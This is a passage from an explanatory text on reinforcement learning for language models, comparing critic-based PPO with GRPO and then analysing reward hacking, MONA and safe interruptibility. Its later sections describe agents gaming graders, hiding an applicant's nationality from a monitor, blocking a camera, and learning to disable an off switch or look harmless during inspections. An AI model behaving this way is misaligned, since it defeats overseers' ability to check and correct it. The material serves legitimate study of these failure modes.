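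How a system can be inspected and corrected depends on whether it uses its value estimates when it acts or only during training. If it uses them when it acts, a wrong estimate directly causes wrong actions, and replacing the estimate changes the behaviour at once. If the critic was used only in training, its mistakes have already affected the policy's weights, and correcting it won't change the behaviour unless the policy is trained further. Inspecting the critic also may not show what the policy has learned, since the two can learn different goals from the same rewards.

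A policy can also hold information about value without a critic attached. When the actor and critic share a network, the features the critic needed stay in the shared layers after its output is removed. Finding out whether the policy uses them requires experiments on the trained network.

### Values, a policy, or both

The three approaches compare as follows, with Q-learning, REINFORCE and PPO as the typical examples.

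| | Values only (Q-learning) | Policy only (REINFORCE) | Both (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data efficiency | High: can learn from old or borrowed data | Low: one update per batch, noisy returns | Medium: several passes per batch, less noise |
| Stability | Can diverge with a neural network; small changes in estimates can reverse an action | Correct direction on average, but high variance | Usually good with limited updates; a poor critic adds bias |
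| Continuous actions | Awkward: needs a maximum over infinitely many actions | Natural: the policy outputs a distribution | Natural, for the same reason |
| Random policies | Only if added by hand, as in ε-greedy | Learned | Learned |
| What remains in the deployed system | The values, which choose the actions | The policy | The policy; the critic is optional |

Other ways of combining the two change some of these entries. In methods such as DDPG and SAC, which are common in robotics, the critic learns Q from stored data, and the actor learns by following the slope of Q. For example, if a slightly larger force would raise the critic's estimate, the actor shifts its output towards a larger force. These methods can reuse old data, as Q-learning does, and can handle continuous actions without searching for the action with the highest Q. But they also bring back the deadly triad and its risk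 of divergence. Errors in the critic are more serious than in PPO because the actor moves towards whatever action the critic overrates, while PPO's actor changes only in response to actions the agent has tried.

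## Training a language model by reward, with or without a critic

Before training by reward, a language model has already learned to predict text, so its probabilities for the next token are a usable starting policy. Training by reward then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers first did this with PPO and a critic. Many have since dropped the critic, but several research groups now argue for bringing it back.

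### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its settings for each part of a training step in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason using reward alone, and R1, which also learned from written examples.

Each training step begins by sampling answers from the model. For every update, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, 512 in all. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first, and up to 65,536 later.

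A program then scores each answer. If the task has a checkable result, the program can be a *verifier*, which compares the final number of a maths solution with a reference answer or runs submitted code against tests. DeepSeek gave a maths answer 1 if it matched the reference and 0 otherwise, and added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

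A request for a story or for advice has no reference answer. Here developers use a *reward model*, a network that learns from comparisons between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a score r, and training usually fits the scores to

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

An answer that scores 1 point more than another should therefore win about 73 per cent of comparisons. The judges were originally people. For R1, DeepSeek had another language model judge each pair four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. It also made sure preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers by their length.

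A reward model only predicts preferences, and a policy trained against it for long enough can learn to write answers that the reward model scores too highly. DeepSeek had observed this problem, called reward hacking, in large training runs, so it scored reasoning tasks by rules alone. The last stage of R1's training ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

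Next, the program turns the scores into advantages, one for every token, and uses them in an ordinary policy gradient update. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that training methods differ mainly in how they compute the advantages and how they keep the update stable.

Most developers limit the update with PPO's clipped ratio, but the limits vary widely. In one stage of R1's training, ε was 10, whereas 0.2 worked best in the original PPO experiments. An ε of 10 allows ratios from −9 to 11. Since a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, a sample stopped counting only when its probability had risen more than elevenfold. DeepSeek found that a lower ε cut off the gradient for many tokens, while a higher one risked making training unstable.

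Many developers also limit how far the policy drifts from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this training. They maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two policies give the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities differ more. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises a policy for differing from the reference policy. The best policy under this objective multiplies each action's reference probability by e to the power Q/β and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference policy chooses "on" and "take" equally often in room 2 of the corridor, where Q is 0.9 for "on" and 0.5 for "take". The best policy then chooses "on" 60 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 98 per cent of the time at β = 0.1.

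DeepSeek set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the policy's drift but set no fixed limit on the total drift. Some developers omit the penalty. Kang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *VIMPO* that reducing or removing it can improve reasoning in some settings.

### The early pipeline

Between 2020 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published pipelines that combined PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences. Venkatraman and colleagues describe the critic as typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that output a single number. Training involved four large networks: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic. Each step updated only the policy and the critic. The reward model gave its score at the last token, and GAE used the critic to spread that score over the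 earlier tokens.

This pipeline also subtracted the KL penalty from the reward at every token. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this may discourage long answers, since the penalties add up over the whole text. Similarly, in the corridor, leaving early became the best plan when each step subtracted 0.5 from the reward. DeepSeek's own method puts the penalty in the training objective instead of the reward.

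### GRPO

That method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), dates from 2024. It has no critic and compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. If r is an answer's score, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

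| Scores in the group | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| all the same | 0 | 0 |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. When all the answers in a group get the same score, the group contributes nothing to training, so questions that are far too easy or far too hard waste computing time.

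When scores can take values other than 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences. Scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 also give +1.73 and −0.58, although the answers are almost equally good. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, warn that the division can give too much weight to uninformative groups like this one. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 become +0.75 and −0.25.

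Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. In the corridor, GRPO would give the step out of room 1 the same advantage as the choice in room 2, although room 1 offers no choice. Suppose a language model writes a wrong answer that starts well, then contains an algebra slip, and ends with a false conclusion. The table compares Dr. GRPO with a critic whose estimates equal the true chance of success at each point.

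| Part of the answer | Chance of success before and after | Dr. GRPO | Critic, λ = 1 | Critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good opening | 0.25 → 0.60 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| Algebra slip | 0.60 → 0.10 | −0.25 | −0.60 | −0.50 |
| False conclusion | 0.10 → 0 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

When an answer opens well but fails because of a later mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of the good opening as much as that of the mistake. As with REINFORCE, this evens out only over many answers. With a critic at λ = 1, the advantage of each part of the answer is the final score minus the critic's estimate of the chance of success just before that part, so the mistake receives most of the penalty. Only a lower λ rewards the good opening of a failed answer, and this depends on the critic's estimates being right.

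Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, suggest another reason why a shared advantage works as well as it does. When a language model processes a token, it uses its internal representations of earlier tokens, so the gradient for later tokens also flows back through those representations. In a simplified model with continuous actions, they prove that this backward signal equals, on average, the slope of the value function. With discrete tokens this is only approximately true, and their bound on the error is looser when the policy is more random. Because the result holds only on average, the update from a single answer is still noisy.

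### Why DeepSeek dropped the critic

DeepSeek's first reason for omitting the critic is that it takes memory and computing time. It also argues in *DeepSeek-R1* that critics are hard to train on long answers. A critic has to predict the final score from unfinished text, but reasoning models often revise what they wrote, so an early passage may reveal little about the final answer.

DeepSeek preferred GRPO to PPO because GRPO needs no separate critic network and no tuning of λ. Its own comparison suggests that these practical advantages mattered more than final performance. On a set of maths problems, PPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most open-source programs, did considerably worse than GRPO, but PPO with λ at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, came close.

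DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo and AlphaZero use to choose moves. The attempt failed because a value model was difficult to train, according to a reader's notes on the paper *DeepSeek R1 Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*. AlphaZero's search also depends on value estimates.

R1-Zero's results probably did more to popularise GRPO than any direct comparison. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have since largely abandoned critics.

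Later measurements partly support DeepSeek's argument about long answers. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on about 563,000 maths answers with known results, then had it score unfinished answers. After 1,024 tokens, it scored an eventually correct answer above a wrong one to the same problem only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. After 4,096 tokens, the figure was 84 per cent. The critic's scores separated easy problems from hard ones after 256 tokens, but the average score of a group of answers also provides that information.

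They dispute the complaint that critics make training unstable. In their records of 74 runs, 23 of the 29 that made several updates on each batch of answers became unstable, compared with 8 of the 45 that made only one. All seven single-update runs with ordinary PPO and a critic were stable. The runs also differed in batch size, reward and other settings, so the records do not isolate the effect of the number of updates, but they do show that training with a critic can be stable.

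### What laboratories use

Developers of several leading open models have published whether they used a critic. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 and K2, and MiniMax-M1 as trained without one, and include ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking in the work that keeps the critic and tries to fix it.

Knowing the algorithm is not enough to reproduce a model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) noted that DeepSeek had named its algorithm and type of reward but had not released the training data or the settings for each stage. DeepSeek has since published many of the settings. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have disclosed even whether they train their current models with a critic or a group average. Their early papers describe using PPO or similar methods, but that is poor evidence about models trained years later.

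### Repairing the critic

ByteDance's Seed team wrote *VAPO* (2025) to show that a well-trained critic could beat a group average. The paper traces the failure of ordinary PPO on long answers to two faults in how people set up the critic.

One problem is that developers often started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. The critic's estimates then rise as the text grows longer, which produces positive advantages unrelated to the quality of the tokens. ByteDance instead trained the critic before training the policy, using complete answers from a fixed policy and their actual scores.

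The other fault is a fixed λ. With λ at 0.95, the score's weight in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end is 0.95 to the power 100, or 0.006. Earlier tokens in a long answer get their advantages almost entirely from the critic's own estimates. ByteDance used λ = 1 to train the critic, and for the policy made λ depend on the length l of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

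With α = 0.5, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 1,000. In both cases the final score has a weight of about 0.13 in the first token's advantage, so the critic's influence no longer grows with length.

Starting from the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B, VAPO scored 60.4 on the 2024 AIME, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and about 50 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Some of VAPO's other changes came from DAPO, including a higher upper clipping limit, which lets the probability of an unlikely token rise more in one round. VAPO also adds extra training on correct answers, so the critic may not account for the whole 10-point lead over DAPO. The result does show that using a critic doesn't inevitably cause the collapse seen in ordinary PPO.

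Better training may not be enough for a critic that judges an answer in a single pass through the network. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. Larger critics were hardly more accurate, and results at every size varied sharply between repeated runs. The researchers argue that some value functions need more sequential computation than one pass allows. Their argument relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture about computational complexity and covers worst cases, so the experiment is the stronger evidence.

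Their alternative is a *generative critic*, a language model that writes out its reasoning about an unfinished answer and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward, because a half-written proof is more likely to succeed if a stronger model finishes it. Without enough information about the policy, even OpenAI's GPT-5 estimated the policy's chances poorly. Larger generative critics were more accurate, and training with one eventually achieved higher accuracy on six maths benchmarks than training with an ordinary critic or none. However, the critic has to write text for every segment it judges, so needing fewer samples does not guarantee less total computation.

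A critic can also receive information that the policy does not have, such as the answer key. Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI call this a *privileged* critic. The extra information does not bias the update if λ is 1 and, given the preceding text, the information does not depend on the token being evaluated. An answer key meets the second condition, as do other answers to the same question and their scores, but the final score of the answer being evaluated does not. If the critic received that score and used it as the baseline, every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing.

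The experiments tested privileged critics with a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and sudoku. The privileged critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary critic on all three, and it beat the group average wherever the two were compared. The gain was largest for sudoku, where an ordinary critic would have to solve much of the puzzle itself to tell whether a move was right. In the program task, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average, while a critic that could see the other three answers and their scores did better than both. These results are rewards during training, averaged over two or three runs, so they do not show how well the gains carry over to new kinds of tasks.

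Kang and colleagues reverse the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty to assign credit to individual tokens without training a critic. In room 2 with β = 1, the best policy gives "on" a probability of 0.6 and "take" 0.4, while the reference policy gives each 0.5. The logarithms of the two ratios, 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5, differ by 0.4, which is the difference between the action values. So if a policy is close to the best one, comparing it with the reference policy can show what each token is worth. Their method, VIMPO, trains the policy so that these token values, after a correction, add up to the answer's score minus the group's average. It beat GRPO on four maths benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, and still led when the researchers reversed a quarter of the rewards.

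### PPO against GRPO in 1,200 runs

Most of these comparisons used only one batch size, the number of answers per update, for each task. Wei and colleagues varied it, because they expected the better method to depend on it. A larger batch averages out noise but does not remove bias. The researchers measure *alignment*, c, as the cosine of the angle between a method's average update and the true policy gradient, so that 1 is a perfect match. They also measure its *noise scale*, ν. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine is approximately

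$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, and one without has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers per update, the expected cosine is 0.57 with the critic and 0.30 without it, so the critic helps. With 10,000 answers, the values are 0.80 and 0.95, so the method without a critic does better. The two methods have the same expected cosine at 1,500 answers per update.

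To test this, the researchers made more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO and GRPO shared the same rule for updating the policy and differed in how they computed advantages. The tasks were:

- two simulated control problems, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, with episodes of 5, 25 or 200 steps;
- school and competition maths, with a model of 3 billion parameters and answers of up to 4,096 tokens;
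- computer tasks in a command-line terminal, with a model of 4 billion parameters, up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens.

They adjusted λ to the length of the response, as in VAPO, and tried three values of α. At α = 0.1, training relied heavily on the critic, and the final score had almost no weight in the first step's advantage. That weight rose to about 14 per cent at α = 0.5 and about 51 per cent at α = 1.5, where reliance on the critic was light. The table gives the batch size at and above which GRPO matched or outperformed PPO.

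| Task | Heavy reliance on the critic | Medium | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 | ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | ahead from 256 | ahead from 1,024 | ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | ahead from 65,536 | level at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 steps | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 | ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 steps | ahead from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
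| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |
| Maths | ahead from 1,024 | level from 1,024 | level from 256 |
| Terminal tasks | not tested | level at 2,048 | level at 2,048 |

PPO generally leads when batches are small, and the longer the episodes, the larger the batches GRPO usually needs to catch up. In maths, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and all the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at 2,048.

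Computing time follows the same pattern. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update matched GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. At 2,048 answers per update, the methods performed equally well, but GRPO needed 18 to 29 per cent less computing. A critic therefore seems most useful if each attempt takes a lot of computing, as when an agent works through dozens of turns to earn a single score.

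The control experiments also suggest that the critic's benefit came almost entirely from providing a good baseline, and that bootstrapping added very little. PPO with λ = 1, which uses the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the version with light reliance at every batch size.

These results may not carry over to the largest models. Both language models were small, and each task used only one starting model. The terminal comparison had only one training run per setting, so its error bars reflect repeated testing, not repeated training. The critics also had information that an ordinary critic would lack. In maths they saw the reference answer and a solution, and in the terminal tasks they saw the grading tests. An ordinary critic might need a smaller budget or a longer task to be worth using. Maths and terminal tasks differ in many ways besides length, so only the control experiments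 varied length alone.

### A critic used as the reward

An inaccurate critic used as a baseline adds noise but does not change what the policy is learning to do, but if the critic's value becomes the reward, its errors become part of the objective. Li and colleagues tested this with their 4-billion-parameter critic. They froze its weights and continued to train a maths policy without a verifier, using the critic's value at the end of each answer as the only reward.

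The critic was accurate by ordinary standards. On answers from a well-trained policy, it scored a correct answer above a wrong one 96 per cent of the time. But among answers to the same problem with the same result, it tended to score longer ones lower. The policy could therefore raise its reward by writing shorter answers, without solving more problems. The researchers tried three versions of the reward.

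| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The critic's value as it stood | Answers became 73 per cent shorter within 100 steps |
| The value after a correction for length | Accuracy on the 2026 AIME peaked at 29.2 per cent, then declined, while answer length drifted |
| 1 if the corrected value passed a threshold, otherwise 0 | Length stayed within 13 per cent of its starting value, and accuracy did not collapse |

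For a time, the corrected value was a better training signal than the verifier, since ordinary PPO with correct labels peaked at only 25.0 per cent on the same test. But as training continued, the policy exploited the remaining bias, and answers became shorter or longer depending on the strength of the correction. In one run, the share of answers that finished within the token limit fell from 36 to 2 per cent, and the critic became a less accurate guide to correctness because it had never learned from texts like these.

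A binary reward limits this, because an answer above the threshold earns nothing extra for a higher value. The researchers chose the threshold using 512 labelled answers, and it matched the verifier on 93.4 per cent of them. After 300 steps, the policy averaged 41.1 per cent on four benchmarks, against 41.8 per cent for ordinary PPO with a verifier. Both started from 40.0 per cent and improved only slightly, so their similar scores are weak evidence that the critic can replace a verifier when there is more left to learn.

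The threshold also did not remove every exploitable error. At the start, the critic rewarded 0.5 to 1 percentage points more answers than the verifier would have accepted. By step 300, the gap had grown to 4.5 to 5.4 points. The critic still ranked answers about as well as before, but more wrong answers passed the fixed threshold. When the verifier scored a random half of the answers, the overall gap at the end was only 1.3 points.

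## Predicting which behaviour a training method will reinforce

The policy trained on a critic's values learned to give shorter answers because the critic scored them higher. Most rewards have similar flaws. Whether training exploits a flaw depends partly on the learning method, because methods differ in how they treat a rare success, how many earlier steps they credit for it, and what they assume about later steps.

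### CoastRunners and hackable rewards

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

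DeepMind (2020) treats these points as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to help the agent learn before it reaches the finish. The shaping in generalized advantage estimation was harmless because each added reward was a difference between two value estimates. Without discounting, these differences cancel over a closed loop, so a boat that circled back to its starting point would gain nothing from them. The points for targets instead add up with every lap.

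Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition of a reward that permits this. Let J₁ be a policy's expected return under the true reward, and J₂ its expected return under the proxy, the reward that training uses. The pair of rewards is *hackable*, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

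$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true return. In the corridor example, always going on returns 0.81 from room 1 under the original rewards, and leaving early returns 0.45. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, going on returns −0.545 and leaving early returns −0.5, so leaving early now has the higher return.

Skalse and colleagues use a household robot to show how easily this happens. The robot can clean the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, and its owner values each room at 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot follows fixed plans, because no plan with a higher proxy reward cleans fewer rooms. The pair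 becomes hackable if the robot may act at random, because cleaning the attic on half of all days earns an average proxy reward of 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns 0 and is worth 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all policies that may choose actions at random, a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable only if both rank the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Almost every practical proxy is therefore hackable. However, a proxy counts as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy return and lower the true return, even if training would never make that switch.

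### How fast a rare exploit takes over

Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers exploit a flaw in the grader and score 1, while the rest average 0.3. The overall average is 0.307, so the exploit has an advantage of 0.693 and the other answers have an average advantage of −0.007. An idealised policy update multiplies each action's probability by e to the power of its advantage, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. (With β = 1 and the current policy as the reference, this is also the best policy under the KL penalty.)

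The average rises as the exploit spreads, but the two advantages always differ by 0.7. Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the exploit by e to the power 0.7, or about 2:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ updates} = \tfrac{1}{99}\, e^{0.7n}$$

| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that use the exploit | 1% | 4% | 14% | 40% | 58% | 92% |

The exploit is in the majority after seven updates. Even an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs only fourteen, because the growth is exponential.

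Actual methods are slower, but they all move the policy in the same direction, towards the exploit. If we treat all the other answers as a single action, softmax policy gradient with a step size of 1 takes about 80 average updates to make the exploit the majority, because its first steps are tiny. PPO takes 22 rounds, as in the earlier clipping example.

A greedy Q-learner, by contrast, can switch to the exploit after a single sample. Suppose it values the exploit at 0 and the alternative at 0.3, with a step size of 0.5. It picks the alternative except when exploring at random. If it tries the exploit once, its estimate rises to 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. This is more than 0.3, so from then on it uses the exploit whenever it acts greedily. With a step size of 0.1, it would need four samples to switch.

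With the idealised policy update, one answer in seven uses the exploit after four updates, so a developer who reads a few dozen answers will probably notice it before it dominates. A Q-learner, however, can go from almost never using an exploit to almost always using it after a single episode. It is also more likely to switch to a worse action because of a lucky result. Suppose the exploit works only one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1, which is lower than the alternative's. If the first try succeeds, the estimate still rises to 0.5, and the agent switches to the exploit. The next failure lowers the estimate to 0.25, and the agent switches back. The policy update would, on average, make this exploit rarer from the start.

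Neither method learns an exploit it never samples. The figure of fourteen updates assumed exact averages, but a batch of 512 answers has only a 5 per cent chance of containing an exploit that occurs in 1 in 10,000 answers, compared with a 99 per cent chance for one that occurs in 1 in 100. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about what training might reinforce by first sampling the starting model many times and reading the answers that score unexpectedly well. If an exploit appears in none of 10,000 samples, its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That bound applies only to the starting policy, because training can lead the model into situations where the exploit is more likely.

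The learning method can also change behaviour even when the reward has no flaw. In *Examining Policy Entropy of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Personalization Tasks*, Dereventsov, Starnes and Webster (2022) trained a policy gradient agent and a Q-learner to name handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Both learned the task in about the same time, but for most of training the policy gradient agent never answered 2, 7 or 8.

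The agent had no baseline, so a wrong answer changed nothing, while a correct answer of 3, for example, raised the output for 3 on all images and lowered the outputs for the other digits. The agent therefore came to guess mainly the digits that had succeeded early. The Q-learner changed only the output for the digit it had guessed, and lowered it after a mistake. Dereventsov and colleagues report that PPO and another actor-critic method also concentrated on fewer actions than a DQN in tasks such as recommending music. They left out the techniques that developers normally use to keep a policy varied, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

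### Credit for a whole episode

REINFORCE and GRPO apply a single final score to every action in an episode. If a coding agent deletes a log file, fixes a bug and passes the tests, both methods make the deletion more likely as well as the fix. If deleting the log has no effect on the score, the updates to its probability average to zero over many episodes. Individual batches still push that probability up or down by chance, and later updates don't systematically reverse the change.

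The algorithm treats harm that the score leaves out, such as the loss of a log the user needed, the same as a step that does nothing. This is why the boat in CoastRunners could keep crashing.

Training can also reinforce a step because of what the policy tends to do next. Suppose the agent exploits the grader's flaw in 3 per cent of episodes after opening the test file, and in 1 per cent otherwise. With the scores from before, the average is 0.321 when the agent opens the file and 0.307 when it doesn't. Training therefore makes opening the file more common, even if the exploit doesn't require it. Once the agent uses the exploit in every episode, both averages are 1 and opening the file no longer affects the score, but nothing removes the habit.

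An accurate critic reduces the credit for useless steps, but it doesn't help with unmeasured harm, since it learns to predict the same flawed score. It can even speed up the learning of an exploit that needs preparation, because the critic's predicted score rises as soon as the agent has prepared the exploit.

### MONA: limiting how far back reward reaches

If an agent writes both a program and the tests that grade it, it can write very easy tests first and collect the reward later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*, because the exploit needs at least two steps to work. Its method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on the reward for that step, so the program's score has no effect on how the agent learns to write tests.

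Ignoring all later reward is the same as setting the discount factor to 0, which makes an agent in room 2 of the corridor take the 0.5. To restore some foresight, an overseer adds an approval reward for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without seeing how things turn out:

$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r_{\text{immediate}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

An overseer who knows that room 3 gives a reward of 1 might give "on" an approval of 0.9, and the agent would go on. If the overseer doesn't know about room 3 and gives no approval, the agent leaves early. Under MONA, the agent therefore learns long plans only where the overseer can see why they are useful.

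The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both in the two that involved language models.

| Task | Exploit | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then a program that those tests grade | Write correct but very easy tests | High training score, poor results on separate tests | Lower training score, better results on separate tests |
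| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the wording | Scored higher than is possible without using nationality | Scored about as high as is possible without it |
| Push one box into a hole; a camera ends the episode when it sees this | Block the camera with a box, then push in both | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

The first two tasks used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent, and each episode had two steps. In the loan data, the applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while her cash flow matched it only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The agent with ordinary training avoided such mentions, but described the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily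 trained agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the monitor rewarded mentions of nationality, but the agent still hid it. The researchers suggest that the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training, so the penalty may have done little to cause the hiding.

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each rewritten application, and the score for that decision served as the approval. Because this approval was based on outcomes, it reintroduced the later reward, and the agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of the text, which the frozen copy detected.

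MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a good plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The method also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing a program that just stores the expected test outputs, and the agent could learn to mislead the overseer into approving a bad action. A compromise is to let reward also reinforce actions taken a few steps earlier. In the camera task, extending reward over more steps helped when the approval was noisy, but made the agent more likely to block the camera.

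These experiments are good evidence that cutting off later reward removes the pressure to prepare an exploit. They are much weaker evidence about the loss of ability in long, realistic tasks, because the language-model episodes had only two steps and the researchers designed all three environments to contain such an exploit. The researchers advise against using MONA on current systems, where developers can still mostly detect and correct exploits.

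### Interruptions and the off switch

When an operator stops a robot, the robot loses the reward it would have collected. If the learning algorithm counts this loss, the robot may learn to avoid the operator or disable its off switch. In *Safely interruptible agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) proved that Q-learning teaches an agent neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them, and that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property.

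The corridor example shows why. Suppose a supervisor overrules "on" in room 2 half the time and makes the agent "take" instead. Room 1 has a button that uses up one step and sends the supervisor away. With γ = 0.9 and no more exploration, the agent's expected return is 0.63 if it walks straight on, the same as if it chose by coin toss in room 2. If it presses the button first, its expected return is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73.

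Ordinary Sarsa learns these numbers because its target contains the action that actually happened in room 2, so it presses the button. Q-learning records each forced "take" as a "take", which leaves its estimate for "on" at 0.9. Its target for room 1 uses the larger estimate, so it values walking straight on at 0.81 and does not press the button.

Ignoring interventions is a fault if the agent causes them itself. Suppose there is no supervisor, and the button is replaced with a glass of whisky. Drinking it gives a reward of 0.1, uses one step, and afterwards turns half of the agent's attempts to go on from room 2 into "take".

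| Method | Straight on, with supervisor | Button first | Straight on, sober | Whisky first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Q-learning does not press the button but drinks the whisky, because its update rule assumes the agent will always be able to carry out its best action. Ordinary Sarsa presses the button and avoids the whisky.

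Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved a general version of this. They add one element to the Markov decision process, a rule that turns the policy's choice into the action that actually happens. The rule can represent a supervisor, a safety constraint, a damaged motor or a drunken agent. They then worked out what several methods converge to:

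- Q-learning converges to the best policy for the task without any modifications.
- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action in its target afresh from the policy, whatever actually happened, and converges to the same policy as Q-learning.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary kind, puts the action that happened into its target. It may not converge at all, but if it does, it avoids states where later interventions would cost it reward.
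- Direct reward search tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. It finds the best policy with the modifications included.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current one. Direct search accounts for both, so it can also favour a policy that keeps a supervisor from stepping in, for example by looking harmless during inspections.

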